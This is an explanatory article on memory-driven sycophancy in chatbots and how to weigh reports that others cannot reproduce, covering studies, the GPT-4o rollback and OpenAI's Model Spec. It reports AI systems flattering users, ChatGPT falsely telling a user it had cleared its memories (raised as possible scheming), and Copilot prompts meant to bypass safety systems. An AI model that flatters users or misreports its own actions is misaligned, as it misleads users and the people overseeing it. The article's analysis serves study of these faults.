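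The filtering experiments are relevant to newer products, which select memories according to the question. When a separate model chose which memories to pass on, leakage fell from 50 to 31 percent, but sycophancy hardly changed, plausibly because the user's belief is usually relevant to the question. A filter that removes notes about the meal-kit user's holidays would probably keep the note that she expects growth to cover her losses. A much stricter filter, which kept only memories worded very similarly to the question, reduced sycophancy from 88 to 14 percent, but it also made models fail in 97 percent of the cases where they needed a memory.

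### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a consumer chatbot seems to have come mainly from a change to the model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that the model praised almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In its longer account of the episode, published that May, OpenAI said several changes might have combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI also said that memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Its offline evaluations had looked good before the release, and the checks it used to approve updates did not include a test for sycophancy.

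ChatGPT started to draw on all of a paying user's past chats only 15 days before the GPT-4o update. Because the model and the memory system changed at almost the same time, as they did with the update of May 2026, the cause would have been hard to identify from outside. Before OpenAI withdrew the update, a user could have checked whether the praise depended on her account by repeating the question without personalization.

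Bhattacharjee and colleagues' findings from three public collections of human preferences only partly support the role attributed to human ratings. People preferred the more agreeable of two replies more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. In many cases, the user's claim was valid and agreement was appropriate. These collections are not OpenAI's ratings data, so they can't establish what happened to GPT-4o. They suggest that the effect of human feedback depends on who gives it and what they are asked to judge.

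### Comparing models across the studies

All four studies found that at least some kinds of stored information about a user make most of the tested models agree more when they shouldn't. The effect appeared with real students' profiles, invented users and commercial memory services, so it is unlikely to come from one unusual test design. The studies also suggest that a memory has more influence when it is directly relevant to the question, though only Bhattacharjee and colleagues and Pulipaka and colleagues tested this by swapping in another user's information.

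The size of the effect depends heavily on the model, and a model that does well on one test may do poorly on another. GPT-5.2 had the lowest sycophancy rate of the 18 models in PersistBench, at 36 percent for a single reply, but in MIST it switched to the planted wrong answer on 41 percent of moral questions when it used Mem0. Profiles had little effect on Claude 4.6 Opus in the 14-model study, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, failed 76 percent of PersistBench's sycophancy cases on a single reply. Part of that gap may come from the change of version, and part from the tests, since PersistBench selected its cases for difficulty.

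Many of the tested systems are no longer current. The newest OpenAI model in any of the four studies is GPT-5.2, which is older than GPT-5.5 Instant. PersistBench includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has been retired. The MIST experiments ran in March 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic rebuilt their memory systems that summer.

None of the studies tested the built-in memory of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Jain and colleagues note that companies do not offer these features through their APIs, so the researchers had to build substitutes. PersistBench is probably the closest to a real product, because it copied parts of its prompt from text that people had extracted from ChatGPT. However, it inserts every memory at once, which ChatGPT may no longer do. Its cases would be fairly easy to try in a current account, because each consists only of a list of memories and a question. A tester could save the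 memories in a spare account, ask the question several times in temporary chats that use memory, and then ask it the same number of times in temporary chats without personalization.

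## What a failed reproduction does and does not show

An outsider who opens a shared link to the meal-kit conversation can read the plan and the reply that calls it excellent. If the user's message opened the chat, the outsider can paste it unchanged into a clean session. Suppose he runs it 20 times in temporary chats with personalization off, and any reply that endorses the plan also mentions the $4 loss on each kit.

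The clean session removed the user's custom instructions and memories, which may have produced the praise and which the link doesn't show. The failed reproduction therefore doesn't show that she made the reply up.

### What twenty blank runs rule out

Suppose, hypothetically, that ChatGPT endorses the plan in 30 percent of runs with the user's personal context and in 1 percent of runs without it. The probability that 20 clean runs contain no endorsement is:

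0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If she invented the reply and the model never endorses the plan, all 20 clean runs will fail to reproduce it. The chance of that failure is about 82 percent if her context produced the reply, so invention makes it only about 1.2 times as probable (1 ÷ 0.82). A reader who considered only these two explanations and gave invention a 20 percent chance before the test should now give it about 23 percent.

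The same 20 runs are strong evidence that ChatGPT does not commonly endorse the plan by default. If it endorsed the plan in 30 percent of runs for every user, the probability of seeing no endorsements in 20 runs would be 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08 percent.

The table puts the three explanations together, starting from invented probabilities.

| Explanation | Before the test | Chance of 20 blanks | After the test |
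|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT endorses the plan in 30% of runs for everyone | 40% | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| It does so in 30% of runs with her context and 1% without | 40% | 82% | 62% |
| She invented the reply | 20% | 100% | 38% |

Here the probability of invention nearly doubles, so the failure gives a reader some reason for suspicion. But about three-quarters of the increase comes from ruling out the common default. Her personal context was twice as likely an explanation as invention before the test, and it is still 1.6 times as likely after it.

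The tester can also calculate the highest default rate that is reasonably compatible with his result. The 95 percent upper bound, p, is the rate at which 20 blanks would have a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 14 percent

He can therefore say that the behavior probably occurs in no more than about one in seven runs without her context, but he can't rule it out. If it occurred in 10 percent of such runs, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of not seeing it in 20 runs, and that rate would be a serious fault in a product that gives business advice to many people.

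More clean runs would narrow this range slowly. He would need 299 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing, at least once, a behavior that occurs 1 percent of the time. If ChatGPT did endorse the plan in one of those runs, that would show only that it can praise the plan without her context, and she could still have invented her own conversation.

Twenty runs in the user's account would be more useful. If her context still produces the praise 30 percent of the time, there is only a 0.08 percent chance that it would be missing from all 20 runs. Its absence from all of them would mean that she invented the reply or that something has changed since she received it.

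### Other explanations and how to test them

People do sometimes fabricate chatbot output. In June 2024, a post on X appeared to expose a Russian troll account that had run out of credits for GPT-4o, and posts about it spread at least a thousand times further than the original. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) reports that the error message in the post could not have come from its models. The message contained invalid code and the wrong model name. Such errors can expose a fake without any reruns, and OpenAI could also check what the account behind the post had generated. In the meal-kit case, a shared link makes outright invention less likely, but the user might still have shared only the most flattering of several attempts. Her data export could show this.

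Chance is harder to rule out, because people tend to post the strangest replies they get. If a reply occurs once in 10,000 runs and 100,000 people ask a similar question, about ten will see it. Each could publish an honest report that almost nobody can reproduce. Repeated runs in the original account would help here too, since a reply that was rare by chance should be rare there as well.

The date of a test matters if the model has changed. During ChatGPT's sycophantic period in April 2025, a Reddit user reported that it had called a deliberately absurd business idea genius and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the hidden system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began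 restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Someone who tested the Reddit report on Wednesday would have used a different model from the one available on Saturday.

Even someone who tested the chatbot early on Monday might have had the same model with different instructions. Willison (2025) compared the two versions of the prompt and found that the earlier one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of the conversation. OpenAI also tests new models on a small number of users before releasing them to everyone, so two people can have different models on the same day.

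Developers often change a product after a prominent report, so a later failure to reproduce the reported behavior is almost worthless as evidence against the person who reported it. In *Gemini response when entering certain phrase?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user found that one English phrase always produced the same sentence in Punjabi, even in a new session. The behavior later disappeared, so anyone who tried to reproduce it after that would have failed.

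Tool use can also make two runs differ. In July 2025, people noticed that Grok 4, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before it answered controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok searched for Musk's posts and answered "Israel". Another user who asked the same question reported that Grok had searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Both conversations displayed their searches, so readers could see where the runs diverged, which a tester with only the final answers would have to guess.

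To test whether missing personal context explains the failed reproduction, the user can compare personalized and clean runs in her own account, using the same model on the same day. If neither set contains the praise, the context she had in March could still have caused it, because her context may have changed since then.

Sometimes investigators don't have the original conversation. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT, and developed bromide poisoning. His doctors had no record of the chat and could only estimate that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning.

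The doctors' test makes the patient's account more plausible, because it shows that the model could mention bromide as a substitute. But they had to guess his question. They acknowledge that they will never know exactly what he read, and he might have received a warning and ignored it.

### Confirmation for the wrong reason

A tester can make the opposite mistake if memory is on in his account. Suppose he runs a small company and once told ChatGPT to be supportive about new ventures. If his context also produces the endorsement 30 percent of the time, he is almost certain to see it at least once in 20 runs. He might then report that ChatGPT praises the plan for everyone, although it does so only 1 percent of the time in a clean session.

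A tester who repeated the question in his own account would not discover the mistake, and might become more confident. *OP-Bench* (2026), a study of chatbots that use memory, plotted how similar their answers were and found that they clustered more tightly with memory on than off. Word clouds from its sycophancy test also showed more deferential language with memory on. These plots and word clouds don't measure how often a tester would get a false confirmation, but they suggest that memory can make the answers from one account look more consistent than the model's answers are in general.

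Many confirmations can mislead for a related reason. In another hypothetical example, 1,000 readers each try the meal-kit prompt once. One hundred have personal context like the user's and a 30 percent chance of getting an endorsement, while the other 900 have a 1 percent chance. About 39 readers will get an endorsement, about 30 of them from the group with similar context. If only those 39 or so readers comment, the thread will show their confirmations and none of the roughly 961 failures.

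People who follow the same forum are likely to have similar context. They may share an occupation, copy one another's custom instructions or choose the same personality setting. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real behavior concentrated in one personality setting. ChatGPT had begun to use goblins and similar creatures in its metaphors. Replies written with the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 percent of all replies but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per reply as without the setting.

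If people confirmed the habit of mentioning the creatures in proportion to how often they saw it, about two-thirds of the confirmations would have come from Nerdy users. OpenAI found that training the model for the Nerdy personality had also made it mention the creatures more when the setting was off, so those confirmations could have led people to blame the setting alone. Use of the words also rose in GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy setting. OpenAI could separate the two effects because it had training records and data on all ChatGPT replies. An outsider would have needed to compare the same model with the setting on and off.

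Confirmations are much more informative when they come from fresh accounts. Willison saw Grok search for Musk's views on his first attempt with a new paid account. In a post that joshua stein (2025) copied to his own website, Willison specified that this happened "without any custom instructions". According to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, other users saw the behavior in fresh chats, and the news site TechCrunch reproduced it on several subjects. A few days later, xAI confirmed the behavior and changed Grok's instructions.

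Even this behavior depended on the wording. When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok ran a broader set of searches and wrote a long comparison. A tester who paraphrased the question could have wrongly concluded that the original report was false.

People who collect confirmations could follow the example of Wang and colleagues, whose survey guided participants to their saved memories and custom instructions before they pasted in the test questions. Users who confirm a behavior could likewise state which settings were on, how many times they tried and how many attempts failed.

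### The memory that ChatGPT said it had cleared

In May 2025, a report appeared on the forum LessWrong that a clean session could not have tested. In *ChatGPT deceives users that it's cleared its memory when it hasn't*, d_el_ez (2025) described asking ChatGPT to delete its memories. The screen indicated that ChatGPT had used its memory tool. ChatGPT then said the memories were gone and, when asked to list them, listed none.

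After more prompting, however, ChatGPT gave 11 examples of memories it might collect about a user, and seven matched real memories in the account. The settings page showed that nothing had been deleted. In a new chat, it correctly reported that it had memories.

The author thought this looked like scheming, in which an AI system deliberately deceives people to pursue a goal. On this theory, ChatGPT considered the memories too valuable to delete and kept a hidden note that it had told the user otherwise. The author warned that the evidence was not conclusive.

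Commenters offered less dramatic explanations. Knight Lee suggested that ChatGPT was writing what an assistant with no memories would plausibly say, even though the memories were still in its input. ChristianKl thought that the deletion might have failed without ChatGPT detecting it, or that the two sides might have meant different things by "memories", but said it was hard to judge without the chat log. Roger Dearnaley asked whether the author had cleared or disabled both saved memories and the use of past chats, because a clean test required both to be off.

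The seven matches are weak evidence for a hidden note. The saved memories still existed, so the product had probably kept adding them to the input, where ChatGPT could draw on them for its examples. Some matches might also have been generic. The author could have checked this by asking for 11 examples from an account with no memories and counting how many fit.

For the second attempt, the author left saved memory on and turned off access to past chats. ChatGPT again claimed to have no memories but mentioned a "software engineer in climate tech". The author considered this too specific to be a generic example, but noted that climate tech was "not exactly my thing". If the detail came from the account, saved memory is a more likely source than past chats. If it was a guess, the second attempt reproduced only part of the first.

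The author then switched memory off and on again. This time ChatGPT replied that it had no memories, and its behavior matched, even in new chats. The author suspected a delay or a caching error, in which the product keeps using an old copy of some data, and called the attempts noisy. The discussion included no chat log, and the author left further testing to others.

The discussion therefore didn't settle whether ChatGPT had tried to delete the memories, why they remained, or whether its false statement was more than an error. An outsider could have tested the first part of the report by repeatedly saving a few invented memories in a spare account, asking ChatGPT to clear them, and checking the settings page. This test wouldn't work in a session with no saved memories, because there would be nothing to delete.

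### When critics blame the user's settings

Other disputes have been about whether a user secretly prepared the chatbot to give a shocking reply. In 2024, a student in Michigan was using Gemini for homework about aging adults when it called him a burden on society and told him to die. A Reddit user then shared the conversation. MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die* reports that some readers suspected a malicious prompt in a Gem, a version of Gemini that a user customizes with instructions and files. The article adds that Gemini might have read a Google Docs file that the shared conversation didn't show.

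The student denied doing anything to provoke the reply. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Google called it an example of the "non-sensical" responses language models sometimes give. Google said the reply had violated its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones, but it didn't answer specific questions about manipulation.

Google's statement is good evidence that Gemini wrote the message, but weaker evidence that no hidden instruction prompted it. Google would have had an obvious reason to mention manipulation if it had found any, so its silence counts slightly in the student's favor. Google also addressed whether the reply broke its rules, but that did not establish what caused the reply.

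That same year, Microsoft did blame users when its Copilot chatbot produced disturbing replies. Davalos and Bass (2024) report in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* that the company attributed the replies to a small number of prompts deliberately written to bypass its safety systems. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, had published one of the conversations, in which Copilot told him that he had a lot to live for, then said that maybe he didn't. Fraser said there was nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about his method.

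Fraser's prompt was public, so readers could judge whether it was a trick. But they couldn't fairly test it for long, because Microsoft said it had strengthened its filters.

In *A bug or Custom instruction?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a ChatGPT user posted a link to a coding conversation in which the assistant suddenly insulted him in Turkish and then denied it. Custom instructions were the suspected cause, but one forum member said that shared pages displayed a notice when a conversation used them, and that this page had none. If the notice worked reliably, its absence would be evidence against custom instructions but not against saved memories. The thread ended without an answer from OpenAI.

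All three disputes involved hidden facts that the developer was best placed to check. OpenAI did explain another case, in which a Reddit user posted a conversation that ChatGPT seemed to have started by asking how the user's first week at high school had gone. Beebom's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Did Message Users First, But It Won’t Anymore* reports that some people called the screenshot a fake, and that the user then shared a link. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT had been responding to messages that didn't send properly and appeared blank, and that it either gave a generic response or drew on its memory of the user.

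A stranger would probably have failed to reproduce that conversation. They would have needed the same sending error, and without the user's memories they could have got the generic version at best.

### Whether to discount unreproducible reports

There are good reasons to give little weight to reports nobody else can reproduce. A user can write an instruction that asks for almost any reply, share the conversation without that instruction and present the reply as the chatbot's normal behavior. Such a hoax takes minutes to make but can take days to investigate. The Grok case also shows that strangers can quickly confirm a striking report when the behavior is common and the prompt is public. If several people with fresh accounts run the exact prompt soon after a report and don't see the behavior, the model probably doesn't behave that way for most users.

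A strict rule against unreproducible reports would reject honest and dishonest reports alike whenever the behavior depends on personal context. It would accept reports of faults that affect everyone but reject reports of faults that appear only after months of stored conversation, however serious those faults were. Offline evaluations are also most likely to miss these context-dependent faults, so users' reports may be the only early evidence of them.

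A failed reproduction is stronger evidence against a claim about the model in general than against a claim about one user's conversation. Suppose a user reports that ChatGPT praised her plan, and someone else sends the same message 20 times with no memories or custom instructions and gets no endorsement. Those runs justify rejecting "ChatGPT usually praises this plan", but they are almost no reason to reject "ChatGPT praised this plan for her". The tester could accurately report no endorsements in 20 runs without memories or custom instructions, give the date and model name, and ask the user to send the same message 20 times from her own account before her memories change further.

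## Deciding whether a reply broke the published specification

Suppose the meal-kit user repeats her question in her own account and ChatGPT praises the plan again. That makes her report credible, but it doesn't show whether the praise broke OpenAI's Model Spec. The Spec lets users change much of how ChatGPT behaves, so a reply that breaks it in one account can be correct in another. To judge the reply, a reader needs to know what the user had asked for and which version of the Spec applied.

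OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions of the Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. OpenAI published the current version on October 29, 2026, and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The fair standard for a reply from March 2026 is the December 2025 version, not rules that OpenAI added later. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so violations are to be expected, though they still count as violations.

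### The order of authority

The Spec of October 27, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level, or the later one if their levels are the same.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | Can a user change them? |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | No |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec, its policies or hidden system messages | No |
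| Developer | The business or programmer using the model, plus defaults in the Spec | No |
| User | The user, plus defaults in the Spec | Yes, by asking explicitly |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Yes, even implicitly |

The model's own earlier messages, tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some.

The difference between the two lowest levels matters most for personalization. A user can override a guideline without mentioning it, because the model may infer her wishes from context or her history. In OpenAI's example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. A user-level default, by contrast, stays in force until she explicitly asks for something else.

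Root-level rules are mostly prohibitions, such as those on helping to cause catastrophic harm. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section discouraging language that could isolate users from other people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Custom instructions cannot permit such language.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the current version of the spec with the previous one and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI moved some individual rules to different levels, such as the rule on controlling the side effects of the model's actions, which went from root level to user level.

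Custom instructions come from the user, so they should have user-level authority, even if they appear in the system prompt. CDT's *How Advanced AI Systems Are Personalized* (2025), a brief from a digital-rights group, describes account settings as a way for users to alter that prompt. System messages have more authority than user messages, but OpenAI reserves system-level instructions for itself, so a user can't give her wishes extra weight by typing them into a settings page.

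One of OpenAI's commitments complicates this: in ChatGPT, customization and personalization "should never override any principles above the “guideline” level". Read literally, this would stop a custom instruction from changing a user-level default that the same words typed into the chat could change. The commitment more plausibly limits what the product does on the user's behalf, because elsewhere OpenAI lets users explicitly override these defaults and doesn't restrict where they write the request. According to thezvi, the current version of the specification keeps the commitment unchanged, so the ambiguity probably remains.

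Unlike the rest of a user's personal context, her age can change which rules apply to a reply. OpenAI created the system level partly to vary rules by "characteristics of the user (e.g., age)". In December 2025, it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, for example, the model should refuse sexualized or violent immersive roleplay. If age prediction misclassifies an adult as a teenager, the model may refuse a scene that she is entitled to request. The refusal would follow the rules for her account, and the error would be in the classification.

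### Rules on memory and flattery

The October 2026 version of the specification has a new section called "Consider context carefully". According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it covers the proportionate use of context, memory and personalization. In one example, a user comparing job offers has previously mentioned wanting predictable hours. The model may use that priority if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

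OpenAI is stricter about using memory to tilt an answer. In an example that thezvi quotes, a user who has previously told ChatGPT "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good reply describes what supporters and critics think of the decision, while the bad reply presents it as the work of a conservative majority making life harder for federal agencies. The model may give a partisan perspective if the user explicitly requests one, but not based on an inference about what the user wants to hear.

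In the February 2025 version of its specification, OpenAI already called for honest feedback instead of unearned praise. It also wanted the chatbot to give the same factual answer however the user phrased the question, and to correct mistaken claims politely.

The examples don't settle hard cases. thezvi complains that many of the new ones have overdetermined answers, so they give little help with difficult decisions. Few people would treat a party affiliation as a request for slanted news. A stored preference for encouragement is harder to judge because it is a preference about how the assistant should reply.

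### Three classes of reported reply

Some replies, such as working instructions for a biological weapon from ChatGPT, break the specification regardless of what is in the user's account. A reader can usually judge such a reply from the posted conversation.

Other replies are permitted only if the user asked for them. A one-sided account of a court decision breaks the Spec unless the user requested it, for example by writing "give me the progressive case on legal news" in her custom instructions. Whether ChatGPT may reveal private information can also depend on what the user has said. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who wants to email colleagues about changing restaurants and has told ChatGPT in another chat that she is pregnant. The email should mention only dietary restrictions. If it mentions the pregnancy, an outsider can't tell whether the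 user had said that her colleagues could know.

Some replies look harmless but should have been different because of something the user had asked earlier. Clubic gives the example of a user who told ChatGPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. If she later requests a chocolate fondant, the model should check whether she wants to make an exception. If it places the order without checking, someone who reads only the later chat would see a dessert order carried out correctly. The model also has to use judgment, since it should not ask when she orders cupcakes for her child's class.

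To see why the posted conversation isn't always enough, let V(r, x, s) be the verdict on reply r, given the visible conversation x and the user's hidden settings s. A reader can judge the reply from x alone only if:

V(r, x, s) is the same for every s the user might have had

This holds for the weapon instructions but not for the court decision or the dessert order, because each of those two has at least two possible settings that lead to opposite verdicts. Running the prompt again can't reveal which setting applied.

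The user's account of her settings is useful but can be wrong. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. Months later, the rule was still filtering out preprints and laboratory white papers that he would have wanted. He found out only after colleagues kept sending him papers the tool had missed. If he had reported that the tool ignored important research, he would have been sincere, but the tool would still have been following his instruction.

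A tester can sometimes remove the uncertainty in advance by adding to the question, "Ignore my earlier preferences about tone and give me a candid assessment." Later instructions replace earlier ones at the same level, so unearned praise would then be much harder to defend, whatever the tester's custom instructions contained. The added sentence wouldn't override a developer's instructions or the rules for a teenager's account. It also changes the input, so the new reply can't show whether the original one was a violation.

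### The meal-kit plan under three settings

The user expects growth to cover a loss of $4 on each kit. If her costs and price stay the same, selling more kits increases the total loss, from $400 on 100 kits to $4,000 on 1,000. A useful reply has to correct this premise, or at least ask how the cost per kit will fall.

The table applies the Spec to three possible replies. The verdicts are interpretations, since OpenAI has not ruled on this case.

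| User's instruction | Calls the plan excellent and ignores the loss | Encourages her but explains the loss | Attacks the plan harshly because of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Violation | Complies | Probably complies, though needlessly harsh |
| "Be encouraging, this is a pep talk" | Probably a violation | Complies | Violation |
| "Criticize my ideas harshly" | Violation | Violation, if the criticism is soft | Complies |

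With no instructions, the original reply gives unearned praise and leaves a mistaken claim uncorrected. The harsh reply is harder to classify because OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance in October 2026 and left style largely to users' preferences. A blunt tone alone is now a weak basis for calling a reply a violation.

The pep talk is the most debatable setting. The user's explicit request for encouragement supports the original reply, since she can override user-level defaults. She may also have already decided and want support before a difficult day. A model that insists on scrutinizing her business could be paternalistic, which OpenAI also wants to avoid.

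Her request for encouragement applies to the reply's tone, not to its judgment that the plan is "excellent". In the current Spec, OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences, or an opportunity to think more deliberately". A loss that grows with every sale is an overlooked consequence. The model could have praised her energy and still told her to fix the price before launch. The original reply would be easier to defend if she had written "I know about the loss, don't bring it up today", because she would have explicitly asked for the omission.

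It also matters where she wrote the pep-talk instruction. It clearly applies to the meal-kit plan if she wrote it in the same chat, but if it is in her custom instructions, it may be left over from another occasion. OpenAI expects the model to infer the purpose of a standing instruction. If she wrote "this is a pep talk" before a job interview, it is a poor reason to praise her business plan months later.

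If the user had asked for harsh criticism, the original reply would have been wrong both to flatter her and to ignore her request. The friendly reply that explains the loss is the best of the three for a user who gave no instructions, but it would not have given her the harsh criticism she asked for. An outsider who saw that friendly reply in a shared link would have no reason to suspect a problem.

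### Notes the system wrote by itself

Now suppose the user never asked for encouragement, but ChatGPT saved the note "prefers encouragement" after a few cheerful chats. This is realistic, since nearly all the memories that Dash and colleagues examined were saved without the user asking.

OpenAI's 2025 list of authority levels has no entry for stored memories. The nearest entries are the model's own messages and tool results, which have no authority by default. If the model wrote a memory itself and saved it with a tool, then on a literal reading the memory is not an instruction from the user. OpenAI softened this rule in October 2025 by clarifying that a model may sometimes give a relevant tool result implicit authority if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

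The current version points to a similar answer. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that memories belong with other contextual evidence that should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. The model has to weigh such evidence because it can be wrong or incomplete, whereas it only has to understand and apply an instruction.

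The note can reasonably affect the tone of the reply, because OpenAI treats feedback and context as evidence of a user's preferred style, and her history can override guidelines. But the note can't justify a favorable verdict on the plan. If a user's own statement that she is a Democrat doesn't justify slanted news, the model's guess that she likes encouragement can hardly justify a false assessment of her business.

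A good reason not to give such notes the user's authority is that the model could record a mistaken guess in one chat and treat it in the next as permission to depart from its defaults. thezvi quotes an example of caution with information the user didn't give the model directly. While ordering pad thai, ChatGPT finds a peanut allergy in an old restaurant order. In the good response, ChatGPT mentions the allergy and asks whether to add a note for the restaurant. Ignoring the allergy is wrong, and so is passing it on without asking.

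It is unclear from OpenAI's list of levels whether leaving a saved memory in place counts as approving it. Users can read and delete their saved memories, so leaving one in place could be taken as tacit approval. But most of the ChatGPT users in the field study didn't know about these memories, which weakens that argument.

The list also doesn't cover a note that records a real request. If the user once wrote "from now on, only encourage me", that request had user-level authority. A note reading "wants only encouragement" is the model's paraphrase, which may have dropped a condition such as "while I'm preparing for the launch". The wording of a note alone doesn't show whether the user asked for something or the model inferred it.

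### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic relies less on ranked rules. thezvi contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026. In it, Anthropic generally gives its own guidance the most weight, followed by operators' instructions and then users', but the ranking is not strict. It also sets a few hard constraints that nobody can lift. Users can adjust some of Claude's defaults, for example by asking for blunt or harsh feedback.

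Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter users and holds it to a very high standard of honesty. Replies about the meal-kit plan would probably get the same verdicts as under the Spec. Claude could give a pep talk, but it could not sincerely call the finances sound. Anthropic also wants Claude to adapt when there are signs that the user is a minor, without drawing conclusions from weak evidence.

The constitution discusses memory mainly in the context of Claude working with little supervision. Anthropic asks Claude to write clear memories for itself and to make any approvals in them easy to verify. By that standard, the note "prefers encouragement" is a poor record of permission, because it omits who asked for encouragement and when. But the guidance was not written for disputes about a consumer's stored preferences and has no explicit rule for them.

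### What adherence tests cover

Developers also test whether their models follow the specifications. OpenAI published a set of prompts for this in February 2025. Its alignment researchers have since described a larger evaluation that pairs each prompt with a short rubric defining compliance. A grader model then judges the reply. In one item, the ideal response is a single haiku and nothing else.

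OpenAI wrote the prompts and rubrics with help from models such as GPT-5, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. The researchers found that the rubrics made the grader's verdicts more accurate, although in theory the grader should need only the Spec. Verdicts on difficult cases therefore deserve caution when a person or model has applied the Spec without further guidance.

A score from such a test covers only the instructions and context in its prompts. An item that consists of a bare question measures compliance for a user with no custom instructions or memories. The rate in actual use depends on everyone else as well:

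overall compliance = Σₛ share of chats with settings s × compliance rate with settings s

Suppose a model complies with the specification in 95 percent of replies without personal context and 80 percent of replies with it. If 70 percent of chats have personal context, overall compliance is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 80, or 84.5 percent. Testing only questions without personal context would still give a figure of 95 percent.

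Adding memories to the prompts would not be enough, because they can also change which reply is correct. A grader that isn't shown the user's request for harsh criticism would pass the friendly meal-kit reply. Each item would need a separate rubric for each setting, and some items would have to include notes that the model should ignore.

Scores also depend on the model tested. On October 29, 2026, the day the new Spec appeared, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce overly flattering language. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the update covered Free, Go and signed-out users but did not change the main GPT-6 model on Plus and Pro. A flattery score for one of these models may therefore not hold for the other.

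An outside study tested real accounts on a question closely related to the Spec's rule about political slant. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), published on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit of 160 ChatGPT users in five American states just before the midterm elections. Each participant asked the same election questions twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges, which were not told which answers were personalized, rated each answer from −3 (favoring the Democratic side) to +3 (favoring the Republican side).

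Repeating each question let the researchers separate the effect of memory from chance. Personalized and unpersonalized answers differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two unpersonalized answers did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's party. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions asking for voting advice, so most of the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized.

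These results are preliminary, and the average shift is small, which could reflect slight changes in most accounts or large ones in a few. The shift is still in the direction that OpenAI's Supreme Court example is meant to prevent, and the audit began two days after OpenAI published that example. But the audit was not designed to test the Spec. To count violations, the researchers would have to identify participants who had explicitly asked ChatGPT for a partisan perspective, because the Spec permits slanted answers for them.

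## Separating a model's disposition from its context

The election audit could isolate the effect of memory because every participant asked the same questions with memory on and off. But it tested only ChatGPT, so it can't show whether another company's model would have shifted as much with the same memories. The meal-kit report has a similar limitation. If the praise appears in the user's own account but not in a clean session, her context clearly matters, but a different model given the same notes might still have warned her about the $4 loss.

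### Three views of what to test

Let f(m, c) be the probability that model m shows a behavior, such as flattery, when given personal context c. People who accept this description can still disagree about which part of f a test should measure.

Testing a model without any user context, f(m, none), lets anyone with API access put the same questions to this year's model and next year's and compare the rates. Personal contexts are private and keep changing, so two laboratories that tested the same model through their own users' accounts could get different scores. A failure without context is also the hardest for a developer to explain away, because nothing the user wrote or stored can have caused it.

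An empty context is still one particular context, though, and a user with a year of stored chats rarely has it. Wang and colleagues therefore want tests to reflect the product as people use it. Their argument is strongest when it concerns the consequences for users. If a chatbot praises unprofitable business plans to people who have memory switched on, those people lose money whether the cause is the model, the memory or a hidden instruction. A test of the product estimates how often users actually get such praise, averaged over everyone's contexts. It can also catch problems that nobody thought to simulate. However, the result may go out of date whenever the company changes any part of the product, and the average doesn't show which part caused the behavior.

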